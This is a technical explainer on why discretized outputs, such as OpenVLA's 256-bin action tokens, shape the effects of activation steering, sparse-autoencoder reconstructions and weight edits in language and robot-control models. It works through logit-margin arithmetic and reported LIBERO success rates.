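# How output discretization limits activation steering and editing interventions

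## How a model's internal state becomes a word or a robot movement

Activation steering is a method for changing what a trained neural network does by altering the numbers it computes on the way to an output, while leaving its stored parameters, or weights, unchanged. Weight editing alters the weights themselves, so the new behaviour persists from one use to the next. Both kinds of deliberate change are called interventions. Researchers use them to control models without further training and to test ideas about how models work. For example, if some internal pattern represents "slow", strengthening it should make a robot arm move more slowly.

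Interventions act on continuous quantities, but many networks end by choosing one item from a fixed list. A language model picks a word or piece of a word, and some robot-control models pick one of 256 numbered ranges for each dimension of a movement. This conversion of real-valued scores into a single choice is called output discretization, and it can hide or magnify the effect of an intervention. A small change in the scores may keep the same item on top, leaving the output unchanged, or it may put a different item on top, and the model then builds the rest of its output on that item.

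### From a hidden vector to a token

Most current language models, and the robot models derived from them, are transformers. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long. An activation is any vector the network computes while processing an input.

The now common picture of what happens next comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written:

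$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the feed-forward block's contribution as a weighted sum, $\sum_i n_i w_i$. Each neuron $i$ has a fixed output vector $w_i$, and its activation $n_i$ sets how much of that vector enters the residual stream.

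After the last layer $L$, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step in one line:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

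LN is layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size, so an added vector has less effect when the stream is large. Only the logits at the last position decide the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this is also the only position with access to the entire input, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

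Every quantity up to this point is continuous. The output becomes discrete when the decoding procedure selects a token. Suppose three candidates have logits of 5.0, 4.6 and 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of about 59%, 40% and 1%. Argmax (greedy) decoding always selects the first candidate. Sampling selects at random according to the probabilities, so it selects the second candidate about 40% of the time. The margin is the gap between the highest logit and another candidate's logit, which is 0.4 for the second candidate.

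In autoregressive decoding, the model appends the chosen token to its input and repeats the process for the next one. An intervention can affect later tokens in two ways. It can change the chosen token, so that later steps start from different text. It can also alter activations that later positions use through attention, even if the chosen token stays the same. A one-time change made after the last layer can affect later tokens only by changing the chosen token, because no attention block comes after it.

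Researchers sometimes remove the first route by using teacher forcing. They supply the correct earlier tokens and score the model's prediction of the next one, so a wrong choice at one step cannot affect later steps. Models normally train this way, but in use they continue from their own earlier choices.

### Ways to intervene

The simplest intervention adds a steering vector $v$ to the residual stream at some layer, with a strength $\alpha$:

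$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to compute $v$ is to take the average activation on examples that show a property and subtract the average on examples that lack it. Because the residual stream is a sum, the added $\alpha v$ carries through to the final readout, where it shifts the logits by $\alpha W_U v$, ignoring normalization. It also changes the input of every later layer, and those layers may amplify or cancel the change.

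Clamping neurons works inside the feed-forward block. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, look for neurons whose output vectors point towards words with a shared meaning, such as "fast" or "up", and group them into clusters. While the robot runs, they overwrite the activation of every neuron in a cluster $S$ with the same fixed value $\alpha$. The stream then shifts by

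$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - n_i)\, w_i$$

The size of the push depends on how active the neurons already were. A neuron that happens to sit at $\alpha$ contributes nothing.

A third method, activation patching, copies activations from another run. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extend it to whole robot episodes. They record the stream while a robot model performs task A. Then they start task B and, at every time step, overwrite the stream at chosen layers with the recording from A. If the robot moves as it did in task A, the copied layers carried the information that determined the movement. Patching is a much coarser intervention than adding a small steering vector, because the replacement vectors are large and come from real runs of the model.

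Weight editing replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta W$. For an input vector $x$, this changes the matrix's output by $\Delta W x$, so the size of the change in activations depends on the input. Ferrando and colleagues describe the feed-forward block as a kind of memory, in which one matrix detects patterns in the stream and a second determines what to write when a pattern occurs. To change one stored fact, an editor looks for a $\Delta W$ that has a large effect on inputs about that fact and almost none on other inputs.

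### Sparse autoencoders and the two write-backs

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features, in the hope that each feature has one recognizable meaning. An encoder converts the activation $h$ into a long list of feature values $z$, nearly all of them zero. A decoder converts the list back by adding up one fixed vector $d_i$ per active feature:

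$$z = \mathrm{Enc}(h), \qquad \mathrm{Dec}(z) = \sum_i z_i d_i + b$$

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs with 32,768 features for OpenVLA, a robot model with a stream of 4,096 numbers. About 64 features are active at a time. The reconstruction is never exact and leaves an error $e = h - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$.

To steer with an SAE, a researcher changes some feature values, which gives a new list $z'$, and puts the result back into the model. There are two ways to do so, and they treat the error differently. Replacement write-back discards the original activation:

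$$h \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Dec}(z') = h - e + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

Residual write-back keeps the original activation and adds only the difference that the edit makes:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z) = h + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

The two results differ by exactly $e$. When nobody has edited a feature, $z' = z$, so residual write-back returns $h$ itself, however poor the SAE, while replacement write-back still moves the activation by $-e$. Jin and colleagues use this unedited replacement to test the SAE. They run the robot with reconstructed activations and count how often it still completes its task. A failure in that test comes from reconstruction error, so it does not show that the model would also break if someone edited a single feature using residual write-back.

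The most common feature edit multiplies selected features by a factor $\alpha$. Under residual write-back, this adds $(\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$ to the stream. A factor of 0 removes the features, 1 leaves them unchanged, and anything above 1 amplifies them. Grant and colleagues note that scaling can only adjust features that are already active, because a feature with value zero stays at zero whatever the factor. Introducing an absent feature requires adding to its value.

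### Robot actions as tokens and as numbers

In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements, and developers usually build one by further training a model that already handles images and text. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source VLA policy of the same name, with seven billion parameters. Its vision encoder turns the camera image into vectors, a small projector network converts these to the format of word embeddings, and the language model Llama 2 processes them together with the instruction.

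Llama 2 can only output tokens, so OpenVLA represents robot movements as tokens. Each action has seven dimensions: changes of position along $x$, $y$ and $z$, three rotations (roll, pitch and yaw), and the state of the gripper. For each dimension, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Using percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum prevents a few extreme movements from widening all the bins. OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with action tokens, one for each bin. The model outputs seven action tokens in sequence for each action, and each token is an input to the next choice, so changing the $x$ token can alter the other six.

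Neighbouring bins represent almost the same physical command. Moving one bin changes the command by 1/256 of its range, or about 0.4%, while moving 100 bins changes it by 39%. However, OpenVLA is trained with the standard cross-entropy loss of language models, which doesn't account for this distance. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct bin, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is on the next bin or at the far end of the range.

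Other tokenized policies use less direct codes. *SCALE* (2026) explains that the $\pi_0$-FAST tokenizer describes an action chunk (several future actions that the model predicts together) by its frequency components, then compresses that description into a variable number of tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. One such token can shape the movement across the whole chunk, which an OpenVLA token cannot do.

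A continuous action head outputs real numbers instead of choosing among tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA that offers the most direct comparison with the original. It replaces the layer that produces logits with a small network that maps the final hidden vectors directly to real numbers. The model is trained by regression to minimize the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated actions, so small errors add less to the loss than large ones. OpenVLA-OFT also predicts all seven action dimensions for eight time steps in parallel, whereas OpenVLA generates one token at a time for a single time step. Any difference in how the two models respond to an intervention could therefore come from these changes as well as from the output format.

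Flow matching is the other main continuous method. The policy $\pi_0$, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, developed at the company Physical Intelligence, starts from a chunk of 50 actions filled with random noise. A component called the action expert, with its own set of weights, computes a direction $v_\theta$ in which to move the whole chunk, given the current observation $o$. The policy takes ten small steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

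$$A^{\tau + \delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

After the tenth step, the chunk is a usable sequence of movements. An intervention in the action expert changes the direction of each step, and each later step starts from the result of the previous one. Black and colleagues also use the term "action tokens", but for slots that hold real numbers rather than entries from a vocabulary.

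The two families overlap more in training than in use. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025) describes a successor to $\pi_0$ that first learns from discrete action tokens and gets its flow-matching action expert only in a second phase. Training on tokens therefore partly shaped the model's internal activations, even though the robot receives continuous commands.

### Closed-loop control and the LIBERO benchmark

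A robot policy runs in a loop. At each time step, OpenVLA receives the instruction and one camera image, with no record of earlier images (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). It produces an action, the arm moves, and the next image shows the result. The policy can correct a small error if the new image is similar enough to the training data. If the error has moved the arm somewhere the training data didn't cover, the next action may be worse. Policies with action chunks receive new images less often. For example, Kim and colleagues execute all eight actions in a chunk before the model receives another image. Tests on recorded images miss these effects, so researchers report the closed-loop success rate, the share of full task attempts that succeed when the policy acts on the results of its own earlier actions.

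Most of the robot experiments on interventions measure this rate in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations and a goal written as a set of logical conditions, such as On(A, B) or Open(X). An attempt succeeds when every condition holds. VLA studies usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial asks the robot to place one of two identical bowls on a plate, so the robot has to tell them apart by location. LIBERO-Object varies which item the robot puts in a basket, using groceries such as ketchup and orange juice (*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, 2026). LIBERO-Goal keeps one scene and varies the task, from opening a drawer to turning on a stove. LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks.

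LIBERO records each attempt only as a success or a failure, so it is a coarse measure of an intervention's effects. Jin and colleagues found that editing one feature could visibly change a robot's motion without affecting the success rate. High scores can also overstate what a policy has learned. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that reliably places a can of soup in a basket but drops it on the floor when someone moves the basket five centimetres.

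Two of these research groups, Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues, have proposed that discretization determines whether a policy keeps working after an intervention. SAE reconstructions leave $\pi_{0.5}$ working but make OpenVLA fail almost completely at most layers, and both groups attribute this difference to OpenVLA's action tokens. But the policies also differ in training, chunk length, whether they generate actions one piece at a time, and how well an SAE captures what their layers compute. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether discrete outputs or these other differences make interventions fail.

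## When a small internal change is absorbed and when it changes the output

Grant and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to small activation errors that change which bin the argmax selects and then compound over the seven tokens of an action. A short calculation shows when an error changes the bin. How the errors compound depends on how far the new bin is from the old one, and on whether the errors cancel or add up as the arm moves.

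### The margin condition

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Spec-VLA*, print some of the tokens that OpenVLA produced for the instruction "Push the plate to the front of the stove". The first action was

$$[137,\ 128,\ 128,\ 109,\ 98,\ 82,\ 256]$$

The numbers are bins for movement along $x$, $y$ and $z$, then the three rotations, then the gripper. Bin 128 is in the middle of the range, so this action moves the hand slightly along $x$ and hardly at all along $y$ or $z$. OpenVLA uses argmax decoding, so each bin in the list had the highest logit at its step.

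Take the first token, 137. Write $h$ for the final hidden vector after normalization and $w_i$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token $i$. The logit of token $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a constant (zero in Llama 2). An intervention that adds $d$ to $h$ raises this logit by $w_i \cdot d$. If $i$ was the original choice, another token $j$ overtakes it when $z_j + w_j \cdot d > z_i + w_i \cdot d$, which rearranges to

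$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot d \;>\; z_i - z_j$$

The right-hand side is the margin, and the left-hand side measures how much the change favours $j$ over $i$. If no token $j$ meets the condition, the model outputs the same token as before, the robot receives the same command, and the change is absorbed. Otherwise, the model outputs whichever token now has the highest logit.

The left-hand side can never exceed $\lVert w_j - w_i\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert$, and it reaches that value only when $d$ points along $w_j - w_i$. A change must therefore be longer than

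$$\lVert d\rVert_{\min} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}$$

to flip the choice from $i$ to $j$. This is the distance from $h$ to the boundary between the two tokens. The nearest boundary doesn't have to belong to the token with the second-highest logit, because a token with a larger margin may also have an output vector that differs more from $w_i$.

The length of a change does not reliably predict its effect, as an example with two numbers in place of OpenVLA's 4,096 shows. Let $h = (5.0, 4.6)$, with $w_{137} = (1, 0)$, $w_{138} = (0, 1)$ and no constants. The logits are 5.0 and 4.6, so the margin is 0.4. The difference between the two output vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the smallest change to $h$ that flips the output has length $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$.

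- The change $d = (0.5, 0.5)$ has length 0.71. It raises both logits by 0.5, to 5.5 and 5.1, and the model still chooses bin 137.
- The change $d = (-0.25, 0.25)$ has length 0.35. It moves the logits to 4.75 and 4.85, and the choice flips to bin 138.

The first change is twice as long as the second and has no effect on the output.

A model's confidence gives a rough idea of its margins. If the chosen token has probability $p$, every competitor has at most $1 - p$, so the margin is at least $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This lower bound is 2.2 when $p$ is 90% and 0.4 when $p$ is 60%. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the probability of the chosen token in each action dimension to predict whether OpenVLA would complete its task. The model was overconfident in some dimensions and underconfident in others. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a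 rack, its confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, then stayed low as the robot knocked the bottle over. A steering vector of fixed strength may therefore change no tokens at one time step and several at another.

### Changes made in earlier layers

Researchers usually intervene well before the last layer, and the later layers then process the changed activation. For a small change $d_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the effect on the final vector is approximately $J_\ell d_\ell$, where the matrix $J_\ell$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the stream at that layer. The flipping condition becomes

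$$(w_j - w_i)\cdot J_\ell\, d_\ell \;>\; z_i - z_j$$

and the smallest flipping change is the margin divided by $\lVert J_\ell^{\top}(w_j - w_i)\rVert$. The later layers make a flip more likely if they amplify the part of the change that favours $j$, and less likely if they cancel it. The final normalization can also remove a change: if an intervention only makes the last stream vector longer, without turning it, the logits stay the same.

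The approximation breaks down for large changes, such as replacing a whole activation. Even then, the direction of the change affects whether it steers the policy or only disrupts it. When Grant and colleagues copied activations from one task into $\pi_{0.5}$ during another, the robot followed the copied task in 99.6% of episodes. As a control, they replaced the copied vectors with random ones of the same length. Over 200 episodes, the robot's movements resembled the copied task no more often than chance. Its success rate on its own task fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to 0% on LIBERO-Object. $\pi_{0.5}$ generates its movements by flow matching, so this disruption didn't depend on flipped action tokens.

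### What sampling changes

Under argmax decoding, the output stays constant as an intervention grows, then jumps when the change crosses a boundary. Under sampling, the probabilities change smoothly:

$$\frac{p_j'}{p_i'} = \frac{p_j}{p_i}\; e^{(w_j - w_i)\cdot d}$$

In the two-number example, the unedited model selects bin 138 with a probability of 40% under sampling. The change $d = (-0.1, 0.1)$ reduces the margin from 0.4 to 0.2, so argmax decoding still selects bin 137, but sampling would now select bin 138 in 45% of draws. A researcher can detect this difference by sampling many outputs. A single output gives almost no information, because the unedited model also selects bin 138 often.

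Sampling can change a model's output even without an intervention. This matters more for language models, where sampling is common, than for OpenVLA. OpenVLA's argmax decoding gives the same action every time for the same image and instruction, so any difference in its first action comes from the intervention.

### How far one bin moves the arm

OpenVLA's 256 bins divide a range that is at most $[-1, 1]$, so neighbouring bins are at most $2/256 \approx 0.0078$ apart. The simulator's controller converts the bin values into physical movements. LIBERO runs on robosuite, a library for simulating robot arms, and uses its OSC_POSE controller, according to RoboVerse, a project that reproduces LIBERO in another simulator. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO Benchmarks* gives the range of each controller input as $-1$ to 1.

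The scale is in the documentation for robosuite's *Composite Controllers*. In its example configuration, an input of 1 asks for a movement of 0.05 metres or a rotation of 0.5 radians. One bin is then worth

$$0.0078 \times 50\ \text{mm} \approx 0.39\ \text{mm}$$

per time step, or about 0.22 degrees of rotation. LIBERO installs an older release of robosuite than the one this documentation describes, so the scale is an assumption. Because OpenVLA sets its bins by percentiles, many of them are also narrower than this.

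The controller treats each input as a change from the arm's current position, so errors can accumulate from step to step. Suppose that one dimension is off by exactly one bin at each of 200 steps. LIBERO runs at 20 steps per second (*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, 2026), so 200 steps last ten seconds, nearly a full attempt on the shortest suite. *DS-VLA* (2026) gives the limits as 220 steps for LIBERO-Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. Errors in the same direction would add up to 200 bins, but errors in random directions would mostly cancel, and their typical total would grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ bins.

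| | One bin | 200 errors in random directions | 200 errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.39 mm | 5.5 mm | 78 mm |
| Rotation | 0.22° | 3.2° | 45° |

A drift of 5.5 millimetres might spoil a precise grasp, but one of 78 millimetres takes the hand past most of the objects on the table. Both cases involve the same number of flips of the same size, so we can't judge the harm by counting flipped tokens.

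Interventions may also flip far fewer tokens than this. If each token flips independently with probability 0.05, the chance that a seven-token action contains at least one flip is

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 0.30$$

About 60 of 200 actions would then contain a flip, but each dimension would flip only about ten times. Ten one-bin errors add up to about 1.2 millimetres if their directions are random, or 3.9 millimetres if they all go in the same direction.

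These figures are illustrative. They leave out the policy's ability to correct errors it sees through the camera, and they assume that the tokens of an action are independent, although each one is an input to the next. They also leave out the gripper, whose command is in effect either "open" or "close". Its most likely wrong value is at the other end of the range, and one such error can make the robot drop the object.

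### Robots that run on slightly wrong tokens

The closest experimental test of these figures comes from Wang and colleagues, who used speculative decoding to make OpenVLA faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Normally the large model accepts a proposed token only if it would have chosen the same one. They also tried accepting any token within a fixed number of bins of the large model's choice. The robot then acts on tokens that are often slightly wrong, much as it might after an intervention that flips tokens only to nearby bins.

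For the plate-pushing instruction, this changed the first action to

$$[137,\ 119,\ 121,\ 109,\ 98,\ 77,\ 256]$$

On the scale above, the new command differed by 3.5 millimetres along $y$, 2.7 millimetres along $z$ and 1.1 degrees in one rotation. By the third action, the two versions were 14 bins apart along $x$, although the limit for any one token was nine bins. The robot had moved differently by then, so OpenVLA was probably responding to a different image.

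Success rates barely changed. Wang and colleagues made 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks in a suite:

| Suite | Tolerance | Ordinary decoding | Draft tokens, exact match | Draft tokens, within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 9 bins | 78.0% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 9 bins | 89.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 9 bins | 85.0% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 5 bins | 52.0% | 50.8% | 55.0% |

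In principle, exact matching produces the same tokens as ordinary decoding, so the 3.8-point gap between their success rates on LIBERO-Goal roughly indicates how much the rates vary between runs. The largest drop from allowing a tolerance was about the same size, at 4 points on LIBERO-Object. In smaller runs with ten attempts per task, success on LIBERO-Goal stayed stable even with a tolerance of 15 bins, or 5.9 millimetres per step. On LIBERO-Long, it fell significantly once the tolerance exceeded five bins.

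Some tokens in these runs were correct. *VSpark* (2026), a later study of speculative decoding for robots, found that Wang and colleagues' public code counted draft tokens past the end of the seven-token action. With the count corrected, each check on LIBERO-Goal yielded 2.38 tokens on average at the nine-bin tolerance. One of those normally comes from OpenVLA itself, so at most about three in five tokens could have been wrong, and some of the draft tokens must have matched exactly. The draft model had also learned to imitate OpenVLA, so its errors may have been more plausible than those an intervention causes. An SAE or a steering vector could push the same dimension the same way at every step, which is the harmful case in the arithmetic.

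Small errors do more damage near contact with objects, where they can cause a collision or a missed grasp. *Spec-VLA* accepts the same error whether the hand is in open space or closing on a bowl. *WA-SpecDec* (2026) proposes a method that takes the state of the scene into account, and it reduced failures near contact by an average of 18.6% compared with ordinary speculative decoding. The study also tested a stronger policy, Action-Codec, on LIBERO-Goal. The policy succeeded in 95.8% of attempts without speculative decoding, 88.6% with one form of relaxed acceptance (accepting inexact tokens), and 95.2% with the scene-aware version.

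Rounding to the nearest bin also does little harm. It shifts a command by at most half a bin, or 0.2 millimetres. Kim and colleagues compared versions of OpenVLA that all predicted action chunks in parallel. The versions with continuous outputs succeeded only 5 percentage points more often than the one with discrete outputs.

### Whether flipped tokens land nearby

These results show that OpenVLA tolerates nearby errors. They don't show that an intervention's errors would be nearby.

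Shin (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA*, measured how far OpenVLA's tokens were from the recorded actions in 100 robot trajectories from the BridgeData V2 dataset. OpenVLA predicted the exact bin 6.62% of the time and came within five bins 40.76% of the time. Uniform random guessing would score about 0.4% and 4%. Exact accuracy understates how close the predicted actions are to the recorded ones, since a token one bin away counts as an error even though it produces almost the same movement. Fine-tuning on more varied instructions lowered exact accuracy to 5.09% but raised accuracy within five bins to 42.47%.

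Even so, about 59% of the original model's tokens were more than five bins from the recorded action. The test was hard because a partly random script had generated the movements, so even an excellent policy couldn't have predicted many of them, and because Shin ran OpenVLA without first training it on these trajectories. By contrast, *OpenVLA* reports that real-robot performance kept improving until the model chose the exact bin more than 95% of the time on its training data. At 95%, if the errors were independent, about 30% of a working policy's actions would still contain at least one token that differed from the demonstration, the same rate as in the illustrative calculation.

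Both accuracy figures compare OpenVLA with demonstrations. To predict where an intervention would move a token, we'd need to know which bins have the next-highest logits. If the logits form a single smooth peak around bin 137, a small change will usually move the choice to a nearby bin such as 136 or 139. If there is a second peak almost as high at bin 60, a small change can move the choice by 77 bins, changing the command by 30 millimetres.

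OpenVLA's training doesn't rule out the second case. Tang and Agrawal (2019), in *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*, point out that treating a continuous action as a set of unrelated classes discards the order of the values. They restore it with an output layer that makes each bin's logit depend on the raw scores of all the bins. OpenVLA has no such layer. *E0* (2025), which introduces a robot policy that refines discrete actions over several steps, presents the ability to represent several separate probability peaks as an advantage of discrete outputs. When there are two good ways to reach an object, the model can give both a high probability and avoid the useless average between them. Because the peaks can be far apart, the output can also flip from one bin to a distant one.

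*E0* also argues that neighbouring bins should acquire similar internal features during training, even though the loss ignores the distance between bins. This is plausible, because similar images in the training data often go with similar movements. But *E0* does not test this by measuring OpenVLA's logits, and no published measurement seems to settle the question.

### Why nearby flips are not enough

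When Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with SAE reconstructions, the success rate fell to 0% at every layer except the last. Scattered one-bin flips are unlikely to explain this, because they would move the arm only a few millimetres over a whole attempt, and OpenVLA kept working with errors of up to nine bins in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The reconstruction errors may not have been small. Grant and colleagues report that their SAEs captured between 87% and 96% of the variance in the activations. Because variance is a squared quantity, the missing 4% to 13% means the typical error was between 20% and 36% as long as the activation's own deviation from its average. An error of that size could be well beyond the smallest flipping change for many tokens at once, including tokens far from the original choice.

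The cause could also be a consistent bias, for example towards the near-zero commands that leave an arm stalled. Feedback could make either problem worse, because a few bad actions can take the arm into unfamiliar positions. Comparing the bins that OpenVLA selects on the same recorded images, with and without the reconstruction, would help separate these explanations. Large jumps would suggest distant flips, and a steady shift in one direction would suggest bias. If the bins hardly changed on the recorded images but the robot still failed, feedback would be the more likely cause.

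## The same robot model with token outputs and with continuous outputs

Grant and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to its action tokens because a closely related model, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed most of its tasks when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. OpenVLA-OFT has the same seven-billion-parameter backbone but outputs real numbers. The comparison is inconclusive because OpenVLA-OFT also generates its actions in a different way, and some of the reported figures are hard to interpret.

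### The reported contrast

SAE reconstructions made the original OpenVLA fail completely at every layer except the last. Grant and colleagues then switched to OpenVLA-OFT and reported a 99.2% success rate with SAEs in place.

Their explanation is that reconstruction errors shift bins, and the shifts then compound over the seven tokens of an action. By the time the model reaches the gripper token, it may be continuing a sequence it would never have produced on its own. OFT has no bins to shift, and a small error in its final vectors normally causes a small error in the command. They conclude that "Action representation, not model scale, determines SAE applicability."

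The abstract of an earlier workshop version by Grant and colleagues presented the contrast between 0% and 99.2% as a main finding. The November 2026 version includes it in an appendix but not in the abstract.

The last-layer result does not fit this explanation well. An error there goes straight into the logits, with no later layer to cancel it. It can change which bin is chosen, and the changed token still becomes an input for the next one. Both parts of the explanation therefore apply at the last layer, yet the robot completed some tasks. When an error occurs at an earlier layer, later layers process it further, and attention carries it to other token positions. That extra processing may cause much of the damage. Alternatively, the SAE for the last layer may have made less harmful errors.

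### What the two percentages measure

Grant and colleagues do not state the suite, the layers or the number of attempts behind the 99.2% figure. If it is a share of attempts, there must have been at least 118, because one failure in fewer attempts would give a lower rate. OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Object without any SAE is also 99.2%, or 248 of 250 attempts. The match may be a coincidence, but if the SAE run used the same suite, the reconstructions did not lower the policy's success rate there.

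A later test gives a less favourable result. Grant and colleagues inserted an SAE at each of OFT's 32 layers and made 25 attempts per layer in each suite, or 3,200 attempts in total:

| Suite | No SAE | With SAE, average over 32 layers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 99.2% | 86.6% | −12.6 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 92.4% | 78.2% | −14.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 81.0% | −17.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 91.2% | 74.5% | −16.7 |
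| Average | 95.4% | 80.1% | −15.3 |

The reconstructions also harmed the continuous model, raising its share of failed attempts from 4.6% to 19.9%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 0% success for the original OpenVLA and about 80% for the continuous model. Success declined in all four suites when the SAE was at a layer after the 20th.

Results for another policy, X-VLA, also worsened between versions of the paper. In an early version, Grant and colleagues reported that X-VLA retained 92% to 98% of its performance with SAE reconstructions. When they covered all 24 layers, its success rate averaged 50.6%, compared with 95.2% without an SAE. They have not published a follow-up like this for the original OpenVLA.

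The one short paragraph describing the OpenVLA test omits the number of attempts, the suites, the model's success rate without an SAE, and its success rate at the last layer. The paper's list of episode counts doesn't include this model either.

The missing number of attempts is the least serious of these gaps. If the test covered all 32 layers, even one attempt per layer would give 31 failures in a row, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the true success rate were above about 9%. Jin and colleagues also found near-total failure at most layers in an independent test. The missing baseline matters more, because without it we can't tell how much the SAEs lowered the success rate. Kim and colleagues reported an average of 76.5% for OpenVLA on LIBERO, so the SAEs could have lowered a working copy's success rate by a large amount.

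It is also unclear where the SAE was inserted. In a draft submitted to NeurIPS 2026, Grant and colleagues described replacing the output of the feed-forward block, but in the latest version they describe replacing the output of the whole layer. Replacing the block's output leaves everything from earlier layers intact, while replacing the layer's output sends the entire residual stream through the SAE. If the stream is much larger than the block's contribution, the same percentage error is much larger in absolute terms. For the original OpenVLA, Grant and colleagues specify neither the location nor whether the SAE reconstructed every token position or only those that produce actions.

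### Whether OpenVLA had worse reconstructions

The available measurements don't support the rival explanation that the SAEs worked better on OFT than on the original model. OFT's SAEs left 7.2% of the variance unexplained on average, within the 4% to 13% range for the original OpenVLA.

A second kind of SAE gives stronger evidence. Grant and colleagues trained some SAEs with an extra objective that rewards similar feature values at consecutive time steps. On OFT, reconstructions from these SAEs missed 34% of the variance, yet the policy succeeded in 46.2% of attempts. The original OpenVLA failed completely at nearly every layer, even with reconstructions that missed much less of the variance, so the amount of missing variance can't explain the difference between the two models.

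But variance is a poor guide to what a robot can do with a reconstruction, as the results for five continuous policies show. X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 all generate actions by flow matching or a closely related method. The percentages are averages over layers and suites:

| Policy | Variance missed, per-token SAE | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.2% | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
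| X-VLA | 0.8% | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 1.0% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 1.8% | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2% | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |

A per-token SAE reconstructs the activation at each position separately. X-VLA's success rate fell by almost half with reconstructions that missed less than 1% of the variance, while OFT's fell by 15 points with reconstructions that missed nine times as much. The small part missing from X-VLA's reconstructions was evidently important for its movements. The original OpenVLA could have the same problem, and its reported variance figures would not show it.

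Mean-pooling causes a different kind of error. The SAE receives the average activation over the $T$ positions of an action chunk, and its single reconstruction replaces the activation at every position:

$$h_t \;\rightarrow\; \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(\bar h)), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Even a perfect SAE would return $\bar h$ and erase the differences between positions. In $\pi_{0.5}$, those positions correspond to 50 successive movements, so the model loses the information that distinguishes the start of a movement from its end. On LIBERO-Long, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 1,862 of 2,500 attempts without an SAE, 1,748 with per-token reconstructions and only 9 with mean-pooled ones. The mean-pooled SAEs still captured at least 95% of the variance, but that figure measures how well they reconstruct the average and excludes the differences between positions.

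X-VLA and GR00T seem to tolerate pooling because their activations vary less between positions, but this tolerance may depend on the layer or the set-up. In single matched tests that the paper reports separately, pooled replacements reduced success to 3.3% for X-VLA and 2.0% for GR00T. Adding only the edit to the original activation restored most of the success in these tests, so the form of write-back also matters.

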